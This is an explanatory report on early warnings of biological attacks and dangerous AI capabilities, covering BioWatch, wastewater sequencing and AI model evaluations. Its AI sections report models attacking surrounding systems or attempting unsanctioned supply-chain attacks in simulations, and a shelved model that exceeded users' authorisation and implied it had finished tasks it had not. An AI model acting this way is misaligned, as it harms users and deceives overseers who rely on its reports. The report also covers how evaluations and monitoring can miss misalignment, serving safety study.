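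Officials were right to wait for further checks in those years because a positive result was so unlikely to mean an attack. Suppose that prompt treatment would save 10,000 people in a real attack, and that 500 of them would die if treatment waited another day. If a positive result has a 0.3% chance of meaning an attack, a day's delay would lose an average of 1.3 lives per positive result. Giving a million people antibiotics at once could seriously harm more people than that through side effects, and it would use up drugs from the stockpile. Officials who did so after every positive result would treat an average of 373 cities unnecessarily for each one that needed it. If the chance of an attack were 25%, the delay would lose an average of 125 lives, and the case for starting treatment during the checks would be much stronger.

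The response also resembled a graded warning, because officials took minor steps within hours and waited for better evidence before taking major ones. They could check an alarm for themselves and kept doing so, like the air-traffic controllers whose conflict alerts were often false.

It is harder to rule out that officials came to take the alarms less seriously. Nobody seems to have published data on whether the calls became slower or more perfunctory between 2003 and 2012. GAO reviewed DHS's training exercises and could not tell how they affected response times. If officials now want so much confirmation that they would wait for the first patients, the sensors add nothing, since hospitals would raise the alarm anyway.

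The more serious risk may have come after the false positives stopped, because officials could dismiss a positive result that now deserves more attention. Those who sat through dozens of calls about harmless bacteria learned, correctly, that a positive meant almost nothing. A positive from the newer tests is probably several times more likely to indicate an attack, though still far from certain, and officials can't learn this from experience if there are no positives. DHS could reduce the risk by giving each committee a current estimate of the odds and agreeing in advance which further evidence would trigger treatment.

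### The replacements that never replaced it

DHS began work on an automatic successor, Generation-3, in 2003. It was meant to be a self-contained unit that would sample the air, test it and send the result to officials every four to six hours. DHS tested two products in 2010 and 2011, one of which failed to meet requirements and did not continue. In April 2014, DHS cancelled the project because it concluded from a study that the benefit was too small for the cost.

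GAO calculated from DHS data that the existing network cost about $85 million a year with one test a day. An automatic network would cost $96 million a year with six to eight tests a day, not counting the price of the machines. DHS could show a saving only by comparing the automatic network with a hypothetical version of the existing one that ran three tests a day and would have cost $205 million a year.

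Local officials also expected more frequent testing to produce more false positives. At the average false-positive rate of 2003–2014, six to eight tests a day would have produced 75 to 100 false positives a year. The increase would probably have been smaller, because the same cloud of harmless bacteria would often have triggered several tests in a row. Officials would still have had more results to judge, and those results would have had less human checking before reaching them.

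The next attempt was Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21. GAO reviewed it in 2021 and still listed it among DHS's technology challenges in 2023. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials and politicians, criticised it in *Saving Sisyphus* (2021) by imagining an anthrax attack on Philadelphia after the new sensors had given nuisance alarms every day for months. The scenario shows only what the critics feared. According to HSToday, a biodefence commission's report called for replacing both the old BioWatch equipment and the BD21 pilot equipment within 18 months. BioWatch still runs on daily filters.

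Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, quotes a *New York Times* article of November 2026 that attributes the cancelled upgrades to a lack of money. GAO, in its account of Generation-3, puts at least as much weight on weak testing and doubtful benefits. Mauroni, who has followed US biodefence for two decades, thinks that DHS was not equipped to evaluate what companies offered and failed to convince Congress that it needed something better. He adds that nobody wanted to be blamed for closing a flawed network that might one day have detected a real attack. Fear of blame seems to have kept the programme running, and it also made local officials reluctant to act on the programme's results.

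A better argument for keeping BioWatch is that it would pay for itself over 30 years if it saved 260 lives in one attack. At its 2015 budget of $87 million a year, it would cost about $2.6 billion over that period, and US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. An attack of the size DHS has in mind would threaten far more than 260 people, but according to GAO, nobody has shown that the network would detect such an attack in time for cities to save them.

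In 2025 the Trump administration proposed dissolving the DHS office that oversaw BioWatch, and Congress dissolved it in the April 2026 budget law. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* shows $84 million for a "Biological Support Program" moving to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. This line appears to pay for BioWatch. If so, BioWatch's funding is close to the 2015 figure in dollars but considerably lower after inflation. The 2027 request would continue to fund BioWatch and move the work again, to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals.

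The network is still growing. In July 2026 another county voted to join, with DHS paying the full cost, according to the county's press release. In September a senior official in DHS's science directorate promised "large investments" in biosurveillance, including detectors for high-risk places, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). The directorate is also offering up to $999,990 in prizes for algorithms that separate threats from harmless background in genetic sequencing data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026).

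## Sequencing wastewater and travellers' samples to find unknown pathogens

BioWatch tests the air for a few listed organisms, and the field test in Ituri missed Bundibugyo virus because its makers had designed it for a different species. A test for known viruses could also miss one that is new to science or that someone has altered in a laboratory. Metagenomic sequencing is meant to avoid this weakness. A machine reads a large random sample of the genetic material in a specimen, and software searches the results for anything suspicious. A network of American laboratories has been collecting city sewage for this purpose since December 2023. It has found measles, mumps and harmless engineered material, but has reported no dangerous new pathogen.

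### Targeted tests and metagenomic sequencing

PCR tests, which BioWatch uses, are cheap and sensitive, but they work only if the pathogen still has the stretches of genome that the test copies. Even an ordinary mutation can remove one of these stretches. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of a change in the coronavirus's spike gene that made one part of some COVID-19 tests fail.

Sequencing doesn't require choosing a pathogen to look for in advance, but most of the genetic code it picks up from sewage is irrelevant because sewage is full of bacteria. Sequencing machines output this code as short pieces called "reads". In a week when 1% of people catch COVID-19, about one read in 7.7 million comes from the coronavirus, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses*. Finding a rare virus can therefore take billions of reads, and producing them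 accounts for much of the cost.

The expense of sequencing is easiest to justify for a pathogen that spreads widely before it causes recognisable symptoms. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981. Better training in clinics and faster scanning of news reports would do little to detect such a disease early, because for years nobody would have anything unusual to report.

### From the sewer to the health department

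SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation near Boston, does much of this work. Its detection team was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until early 2026. It formed the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs (CASPER) with several university laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected up to December 2025 from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, and the laboratories produced about a billion read pairs from each sample. The results followed the same trends as targeted tests and clinical data for the coronavirus, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus, which is good evidence that the method measures real infections.

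To find engineered viruses, the software looks for reads that begin like a known virus and continue with something that does not belong there. Laboratory processing sometimes joins unrelated fragments by accident, but it rarely joins the same two at exactly the same point twice. The software therefore normally flags a junction only after seeing it at least twice. The Nucleic Acid Observatory tried different settings on 35 billion read pairs from municipal sewage:

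| Times the same junction must appear | Junctions flagged for a person to check |
|---|---|
| Once | About 12,000 |
| Twice | 14 |
| Three times | 4 |

One of the 14 flags was for an engineered virus, a harmless laboratory tool derived from HIV, which all three settings found. Eight were for accidental joins between gut viruses and bacteria, and the other five appeared because the team's reference databases were incomplete. Thirteen of the 14 flags (93%) were therefore false, but only the team's own analysts saw them. A stricter setting saves analysts' time but needs more sequencing to find the same virus, which costs more money or delays detection.

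By July 2025 the team had analysed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 junctions, according to SecureBio (2025), which classed 43 of them as "benign positives", apparently engineered material that posed no threat. Advanced AI models now do the first review, using a written rubric and a tool for searching genetic databases. SecureBio (2026) says this has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%. It does not report the share of important flags that the models wrongly dismiss, which matters more for safety than the time saved.

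If a flag remains unexplained, staff try to reconstruct the surrounding genome. In a case described in *Evaluating Outward Assembly on a Surprising Junction* (Fields, 2025), the software found part of the coronavirus attached to a synthetic sequence. Another program searched 22 billion read pairs for overlapping fragments and pieced together 1,371 letters of the hybrid in 113 minutes, for about $19 of computing. The synthetic part matched a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the laboratory processing the samples had been using. The laboratory also worked with the coronavirus, so the hybrid was almost certainly contamination.

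Another false lead was a genetic sequence that combined cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, with synthetic material. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) concluded that it was most likely waste from vaccine research. Unlike the contamination, this was engineered material that was really in the sewer and had been correctly detected, but a warning of an attack based on it would have been a false alarm.

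The team first tested the software in a simulation with 35 human viruses, where it flagged 1.2% of reads from altered genomes and 0.003% from unaltered ones. The 1.2% figure is low mainly because most reads from an altered virus do not include the junction. Staff then added three kinds of harmless engineered particles to real sewage. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Testing Genetic Engineering Detection with Spike-Ins* reports that the software detected all three, did slightly better than in the simulation, and flagged none of them in the control sample.

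### Measles in the sewers

The network's most useful detections so far have been of known viruses. By March 2026 it had found measles 21 times. The first time, the virus came from a single patient in an area of more than a million people. The network's fastest result took seven days, from collecting the sample on 9 March to notifying a local public health partner on 16 March. SecureBio thinks it can reduce this to five days, and to three with much more money.

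A different sequencing programme detected measles in Houston's sewage in early January 2025, less than two weeks before the city confirmed two cases in the same area, according to Envirotech Online's *How sequencing-based wastewater epidemiology detected measles first* (2025). If sequencing takes a week, the health department loses about half of such a lead.

These results show that sequencing can pick up very rare infections, but not how reliably. SecureBio acknowledges that measuring reliability would require counting the areas where it missed measles cases. Measles is also easier to detect than an engineered virus, because a fragment from almost anywhere in its genome can identify it, even if the fragment doesn't contain a junction. A PCR test for measles also already exists. Several states have used wastewater testing against recent outbreaks, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC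 wastewater surveillance funding drying up*.

### How many people would catch the virus first?

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (*The Lancet Microbe*, 2025), Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated what detection would cost. They searched 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies for 11 human viruses and estimated how many people had each virus in each place and period. They then related the two with a statistical model to estimate the share of reads expected to come from a virus if 1% of people caught it in a week.

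From this they calculated how much sequencing a single site would need to collect 100 reads of a virus before a chosen share of people had caught it. The shares in the table are targets the researchers set, not levels at which anyone detected an outbreak. Each range runs from the most to the least favourable study.

| Share of people infected by the time of detection | Norovirus, cost per year | SARS-CoV-2, cost per year | SARS-CoV-2 with enrichment, cost per year |
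|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $52,000–141,000 | $144,000–11.8 million | $69,000–101,000 |
| 0.01% | $141,000–5.9 million | $2 million–over $1 billion | $69,000–287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut and reaches the sewer in large amounts. Respiratory viruses are harder to find. Influenza was absent from the ordinary sequencing data and appeared only in samples that one laboratory had enriched, using probes that pull out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses. CASPER's much deeper sequencing has since tracked influenza A.

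Enrichment makes the coronavirus affordable to detect even at 0.01%, but it partly brings back the weakness of targeted tests. The probes favour the viruses they target, and Grimm and colleagues warn that they may make unexpected ones harder to detect. A sensible network would probably use enriched sequencing for known threats and ordinary sequencing for everything else.

Results varied widely between studies as well as between viruses. For the same weekly rate of COVID-19, the share of coronavirus reads differed about 600-fold. Stormwater, the time sewage spends in the pipes and laboratory methods may all contribute, but the data are insufficient to separate their effects. Choosing better sites and methods might therefore improve detection more than buying extra sequencing. The evidence comes from only four studies, and several of the researchers work for SecureBio, although their cost estimates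 do not favour the method.

### Depth, cost and days gained

The Nucleic Acid Observatory simulated an engineered virus that reaches sewage in the same amounts as the coronavirus. It compared a small weekly sequencing run with a large one. The simulation issued an alert once the same junction had appeared in two different samples.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Read pairs per week | 10 billion | 25 billion |
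| Cost per run | $13,000 | $22,000 |
| Share of people infected at the alert (median) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share infected at the alert in the worst tenth of simulations | 1.2% or more | 0.5% or more |

The large run costs $9,000 more a week, or $468,000 a year, and halves the number of infections at the time of the alert. This gains one doubling time, so the number of days depends on how fast the virus spreads. More generally, if an outbreak is growing exponentially, multiplying the number of reads by *k* gains at most

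doubling time × log₂(*k*) days.

Faster processing gains the same number of days for any virus:

| Infections double every | Days gained by the large run | Days gained by cutting turnaround from seven days to three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 4 |
| 5 days | 5 | 4 |
| 30 days | 30 | 4 |

Extra sequencing depth is thus most valuable against a slow, silent virus, which is also the kind that doctors are most likely to miss. Speed matters more against a fast one. If a slow, silent virus appeared once in 50 years, the large run would cost an extra $23 million per event. If a life is valued at roughly $10 million, the run would need to save only three lives to justify that cost, provided that a government acted on the alert.

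The estimate of 0.2% may be too low. It relies on an early figure for how much coronavirus one study found in sewage. Grimm and colleagues later estimated about half as much, which would roughly double the share of people infected by the time of the alert. Even 0.2% of the 13 million people whom CASPER covers is 26,000 infections, about a hundred times the number of suspected cases when Congo announced the Bundibugyo epidemic. Hospitals should notice a virus that quickly makes people severely ill long before it infects that many. Sewage sequencing is therefore mainly a backstop for diseases that hospitals do not recognise, at least at present costs.

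### Aircraft, airports and nasal swabs

Samples from travellers could reveal a foreign outbreak before the pathogen is detectable in a city's sewers. The CDC's Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance programme collects nasal swabs and aircraft waste, according to rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch supports concentrating on high-risk groups. He argues that detecting new threats, unlike measuring how common a disease is, does not require a representative sample of the population.

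Sequencing aircraft waste may also find rarer infections than the same amount of sequencing of municipal sewage. SecureBio, working with the CDC and the company Ginkgo Biosecurity, compared the two and found that human viruses made up a much larger fraction of the reads from aircraft (McLaren, 2026, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*). This is probably because lavatory tanks contain less of the other material that enters a city's sewers. SecureBio calls the result preliminary and wants more samples.

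However, a wastewater sample cannot identify the infected passenger, who will have left the airport long before a result arrives. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps at a site downstream from an international airport. The genome exactly matched a vaccine strain that American doctors do not use, so it had probably come from a traveller recently vaccinated abroad. Sequencing was precise enough to avoid a false alarm about mumps, but nobody could have traced the traveller to confirm the source.

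Nasal swabs often reveal more of a virus's genome than sewage does. SecureBio's staff had collected more than 16,000 swabs from people in Boston by March 2026, and they could reconstruct nearly the whole genome of many of the viruses they found. That would make it easier to judge whether an unfamiliar virus was dangerous. But swabbing requires staff to recruit people in public places, whereas one sewage sample can cover a million people with no recruitment.

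### National programmes and their money

The United States has a large wastewater network, but it tests mainly for known pathogens. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams et al., 2025) reports that the federal government put more than $500 million into the National Wastewater Surveillance System between 2021 and 2024, and that the system collected data from over a thousand sites. The paper, whose authors include researchers at the RAND Corporation, estimates that such a system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. Targeted testing for a new virus, however, can begin only after someone has identified the virus and designed a test.

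The network's funding was due to run out on 30 September 2025, and long-term funding was still uncertain in 2026. In March 2026 two senators, one from each party, introduced the PREDICT Act, which would fund state and local monitoring. A month later President Trump asked Congress to cut the health department's discretionary budget for 2027 by 12.5%.

According to the CDC, the same budget request supports Biothreat Radar, a new CDC system that would include metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had already cited it as an example of what the agency could do. But NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist* reports that people inside and outside the CDC said it did not seem to exist yet. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes building the system for up to $100 million a year. That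 is less than the government spent each year on the existing wastewater network, but far more than CASPER has. CASPER relies mainly on philanthropy, including a $3.03 million grant from Open Philanthropy for three large sequencing runs a week. Like ProMED, it could lose much of its capacity if a few donors changed their priorities.

Britain has made more progress in hospitals. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, describes 18 National Health Service sites that sequence samples from patients with severe respiratory illness. They reach a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Eight large hospitals also send results to a national platform. Doctors can use the results to treat their patients, which gives hospitals a reason to keep sequencing between emergencies. However, the system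 cannot find a virus before it makes someone seriously ill.

Britain had 31 wastewater sites by July, with targeted tests for 12 priority pathogens. In September 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) announced a more ambitious programme, PRISM, which will sequence samples from hospitals and busy places such as transport hubs. The agency says PRISM could detect previously unknown pathogens. The new funding is £3 million over two years, which is not much more per year than the $1.5 million that the Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated for one large run a week. PRISM can use existing laboratories, but the funding still seems too small for frequent deep sequencing across England.

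### Confirming a virus that looks engineered

When CASPER finds measles, a local health department can order a standard test and look for patients. It is less clear who would confirm a new engineered virus, since no standard test would exist and a local department would have no experience of such a case. The finding might also be evidence of a crime, or of an accident that a laboratory would prefer not to report.

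Britain's Microbial Forensics Consortium, a network of laboratories under the defence ministry's science agency, has drafted but not finalised procedures for raising an alert and for keeping samples fit to serve as legal evidence. The consortium and Canada's public health agency have also run a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering. The consortium does not expect to declare an initial capability until 2027. It plans a tabletop exercise on a deliberate release, which could test who would contact whom.

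Finding the same sequence in two samples is not enough to rule out contamination if one laboratory processed both. The coronavirus hybrid that Fields investigated appeared in nine distinct read pairs from a handful of samples, so it easily passed the software's rule of two. A second laboratory should therefore test an untouched portion of the original sample. Finding the sequence later in a sample from another city would be stronger evidence of an epidemic, because laboratory waste usually stays local.

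Waiting for that evidence would make an alarm more reliable but give a virus time to spread, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in 200 unexplained engineered sequences comes from a spreading virus. The chance of finding the sequence in a second city the following week is 80% if it comes from a spreading virus and 2% if it comes from laboratory waste. A second finding then raises the probability of a spreading virus from 0.5% to 17%. But if infections double every five days, there will be 2.6 times as many by the end of that week.

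I think this favours telling a few government scientists privately before the second finding, and the public after it. If the private notice costs officials $50,000 in staff time and laboratory work, and the danger has a 0.5% chance of being real, the notice is worthwhile if it averts an average loss of more than $10 million when the danger is real. A public warning of a possible attack needs a much higher probability because it could start a panic or lead to an accusation against another country.

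Even private notices need some screening. At the rate of benign positives up to July 2025, three large runs a week would produce three or four engineered but harmless findings each week. An agency that heard about all of them might soon treat them as routine. If it heard only about the unexplained ones, each would still deserve attention. Urgent checks also need funding, and the Open Philanthropy grant included a $50,000 reserve for a seriously concerning discovery, enough for about two large sequencing runs.

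### What to publish

The Nucleic Acid Observatory has kept its detection code private because the details could help someone design a virus that the software would miss. For the same reason, it did not label the viruses on a chart of how well the software detected each one. These precautions are reasonable, but they make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes or check the claimed sensitivity. Independent scientists could still test the system by sending it coded samples, some containing harmless engineered material, and publishing only the overall score. The team hopes to fix the weaknesses that prevent it from releasing the code.

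A real discovery would pose the harder problem of how much to disclose. At the National Academies' workshop, Aparupa Sengupta of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, warned that malicious people could exploit surveillance findings about harmful new variants. Withholding everything would also be dangerous, because doctors need to know the symptoms and where the virus is spreading, and test makers need at least part of its genome.

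Officials could publish the location and the precautions immediately, give the necessary parts of the genome to vetted laboratories, and withhold any explanation of how the changes made the virus more dangerous. CASPER would need its own rule, because it normally puts all its raw sequencing data in a public archive. Lipsitch suggests that decisions made quickly in an emergency should have an expiry date. If this applied to secrecy, officials would have to justify withholding the information again after a week or a month, when more laboratories had examined the virus and the public might need the missing details to protect itself.

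## Tests of new AI models as warnings of dangerous capabilities

AI developers test whether someone could use their new models to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A worrying result can warn of the danger before anyone has misused the model, whereas sewage sequencing can find an engineered virus only after it has infected people. But these tests measure what a model can do, and whether that leads to harm depends on who gets the model, what they attempt and what stops them, so the warnings are hard to check afterwards. Most of the important warnings so far have also come from the companies that sell the models.

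### From a threat scenario to a decision

Developers start with a threat scenario, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree using a chatbot to make a known biological weapon. They then set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of testing by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Researchers then evaluate each new model, and staff judge whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, limits access or delays the release.

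Evaluations rarely measure the threshold directly, because evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes a planning exercise that Anthropic used instead in 2025. Contractors in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

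Results from groups this small are imprecise. Suppose each group has nine people, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the group with Claude scores 20 points higher on average, the 95% confidence interval for the true benefit runs from about zero to 40 points. Staff could reasonably conclude from that result that Claude helped a great deal or not at all.

The wording of a threshold can leave as much room for judgement as the data. OpenAI's two upper ratings are High and Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start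 to finish, given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong the defences must be.

### Company and government testers

A developer can test a model during training and stop work the same day if a result is alarming. Outside testers usually see the model later and know less about it, but they don't lose sales if they recommend a delay.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and can publish warnings, but it cannot itself hold back a release. In 2024 its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then under another name, joined it in testing an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. In July 2026 the two bodies reported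 that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in cyber ability, according to AISI's list of publications, and such a finding can prevent unnecessary alarm.

Developers also invite private evaluators, notably METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, to test their models. Developers may give METR confidential data, but they also negotiate what it may publish.

### The precautionary alarms of 2025

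In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for this risk. Its safeguards plan included automatic filters that check conversations as they happen, monitoring afterwards, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and a rapid response when someone does.

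OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology, which covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In July it treated its new ChatGPT agent as the first to reach that level, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that several leading developers had recently added safeguards as a precaution.

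Both companies issued their warnings at a low probability, which is consistent with the cost–loss rule when precautions are a small burden compared with the possible harm. Waiting for proof would mean waiting for either a realistic trial of weapon-making or an actual attack.

### What would count as a false alarm?

The two warnings are better judged by whether the models had the ability that the companies could not rule out than by whether an attack followed. The absence of a biological attack since 2025 doesn't make them false alarms, because such attacks are very rare with or without AI, and the safeguards may have stopped one.

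Nobody seems to have published a larger version of Anthropic's trial with the same model. The closest check is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. About 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference of roughly four people versus five. Participants with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in this way, but it is far from conclusive because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

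Later models give more reason for concern. By April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the threshold for known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, although it still called the catastrophic risk very low. If Claude Opus 4 lacked the ability, its safeguards came about eleven months before a model that probably needed them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls this the industry's first known admission of such misuse. The attempts show that some people want this help, but they don't show that the models of 2025 could have provided it.

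The early safeguards also blocked harmless conversations, largely those of biologists. In a public reply that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that keeping missed threats very low means accepting significant numbers of false positives, and that competitors use this to sell their own models. False positives are numerous when real threats are rare. If one biology conversation in a million is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it blocks about 10,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one it could catch.

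The warning led Anthropic to add biological filters, but they provided less protection than the company intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

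### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber warning

OpenAI's next major precautionary warning was easier to check. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion only the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored the rest more closely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its cyber abilities.

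Further tests supported the warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests run by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

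OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, so the public had 27 days' notice of a possible Critical model but only two days' notice that the company had confirmed it. The release was phased, starting with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI reported that in its tests Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have stopped some of the requests that the models did not refuse.

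OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to respect its users' limits and the company's rules. In one simulated test, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK institute published results from a different simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The two results are compatible because, as OpenAI noted in a 9 September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

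### The model OpenAI did not release

On the day the UK institute published that simulation, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says this was because the model did not stay well enough within what users had authorised and did not report accurately enough what it had done. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that the model implied it had completed tasks when it had not.

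Unlike a capability threshold, this decision concerned the model's behaviour. How capable a model is does not determine whether it follows instructions or deceives its users. OpenAI also gave up a product on the eve of its annual developer conference, which makes the warning more credible. However, the press accounts give no figures for how far the model fell short, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was cautious or had little choice. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

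### Britain's hardest simulated network

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported that both released Astra models had beaten Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The network has three separate parts for ordinary office work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that detects attacks on individual computers. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find in the institute's earlier tests, but not in this one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. The institute told it, without giving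 hints, to obtain a stored form of the password for the research network's main administrator, which would give it control of that part.

| Test | Model | Complete successes | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, planted route) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
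| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The first row comes from AISI, which reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the earlier test. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 attempts.

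The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the network was probably better protected than many real ones, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The institute considers its results a minimum because the models might have done better with a bigger budget or a human assistant.

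The institute says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The result matches much of the second condition, because the models were given only a goal and invented their own methods against a hardened target. It doesn't fully match "from start to finish", because the error let the models skip the first stage of the attack. As the NCSC pointed out, it also doesn't show whether they could evade a capable security team. The rating doesn't depend on Zero Energy alone, since OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests are separate evidence for the first condition.

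The finding came rather late for an early warning, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks. It is mainly useful to defenders preparing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI had found earlier that these models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months. If that gap held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027, one to four months after the announcement. The gap may well be longer this time, because AISI cautioned that it did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI says only that comparable models may appear in 2027.

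The NCSC responded to the result by telling organisations to review risk assessments from 2025 or earlier, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and install security updates within hours. This advice is worth following even if the institute overestimated the models' abilities, because ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The remaining danger is that a developer tests a dangerous model and finds nothing alarming. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still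 limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

That doubt greatly reduces what a reassuring result is worth. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned is 5% before testing, and the tests never raise a false alarm:

| Share of dangerous models the tests detect | Chance of danger after a clean result |
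|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

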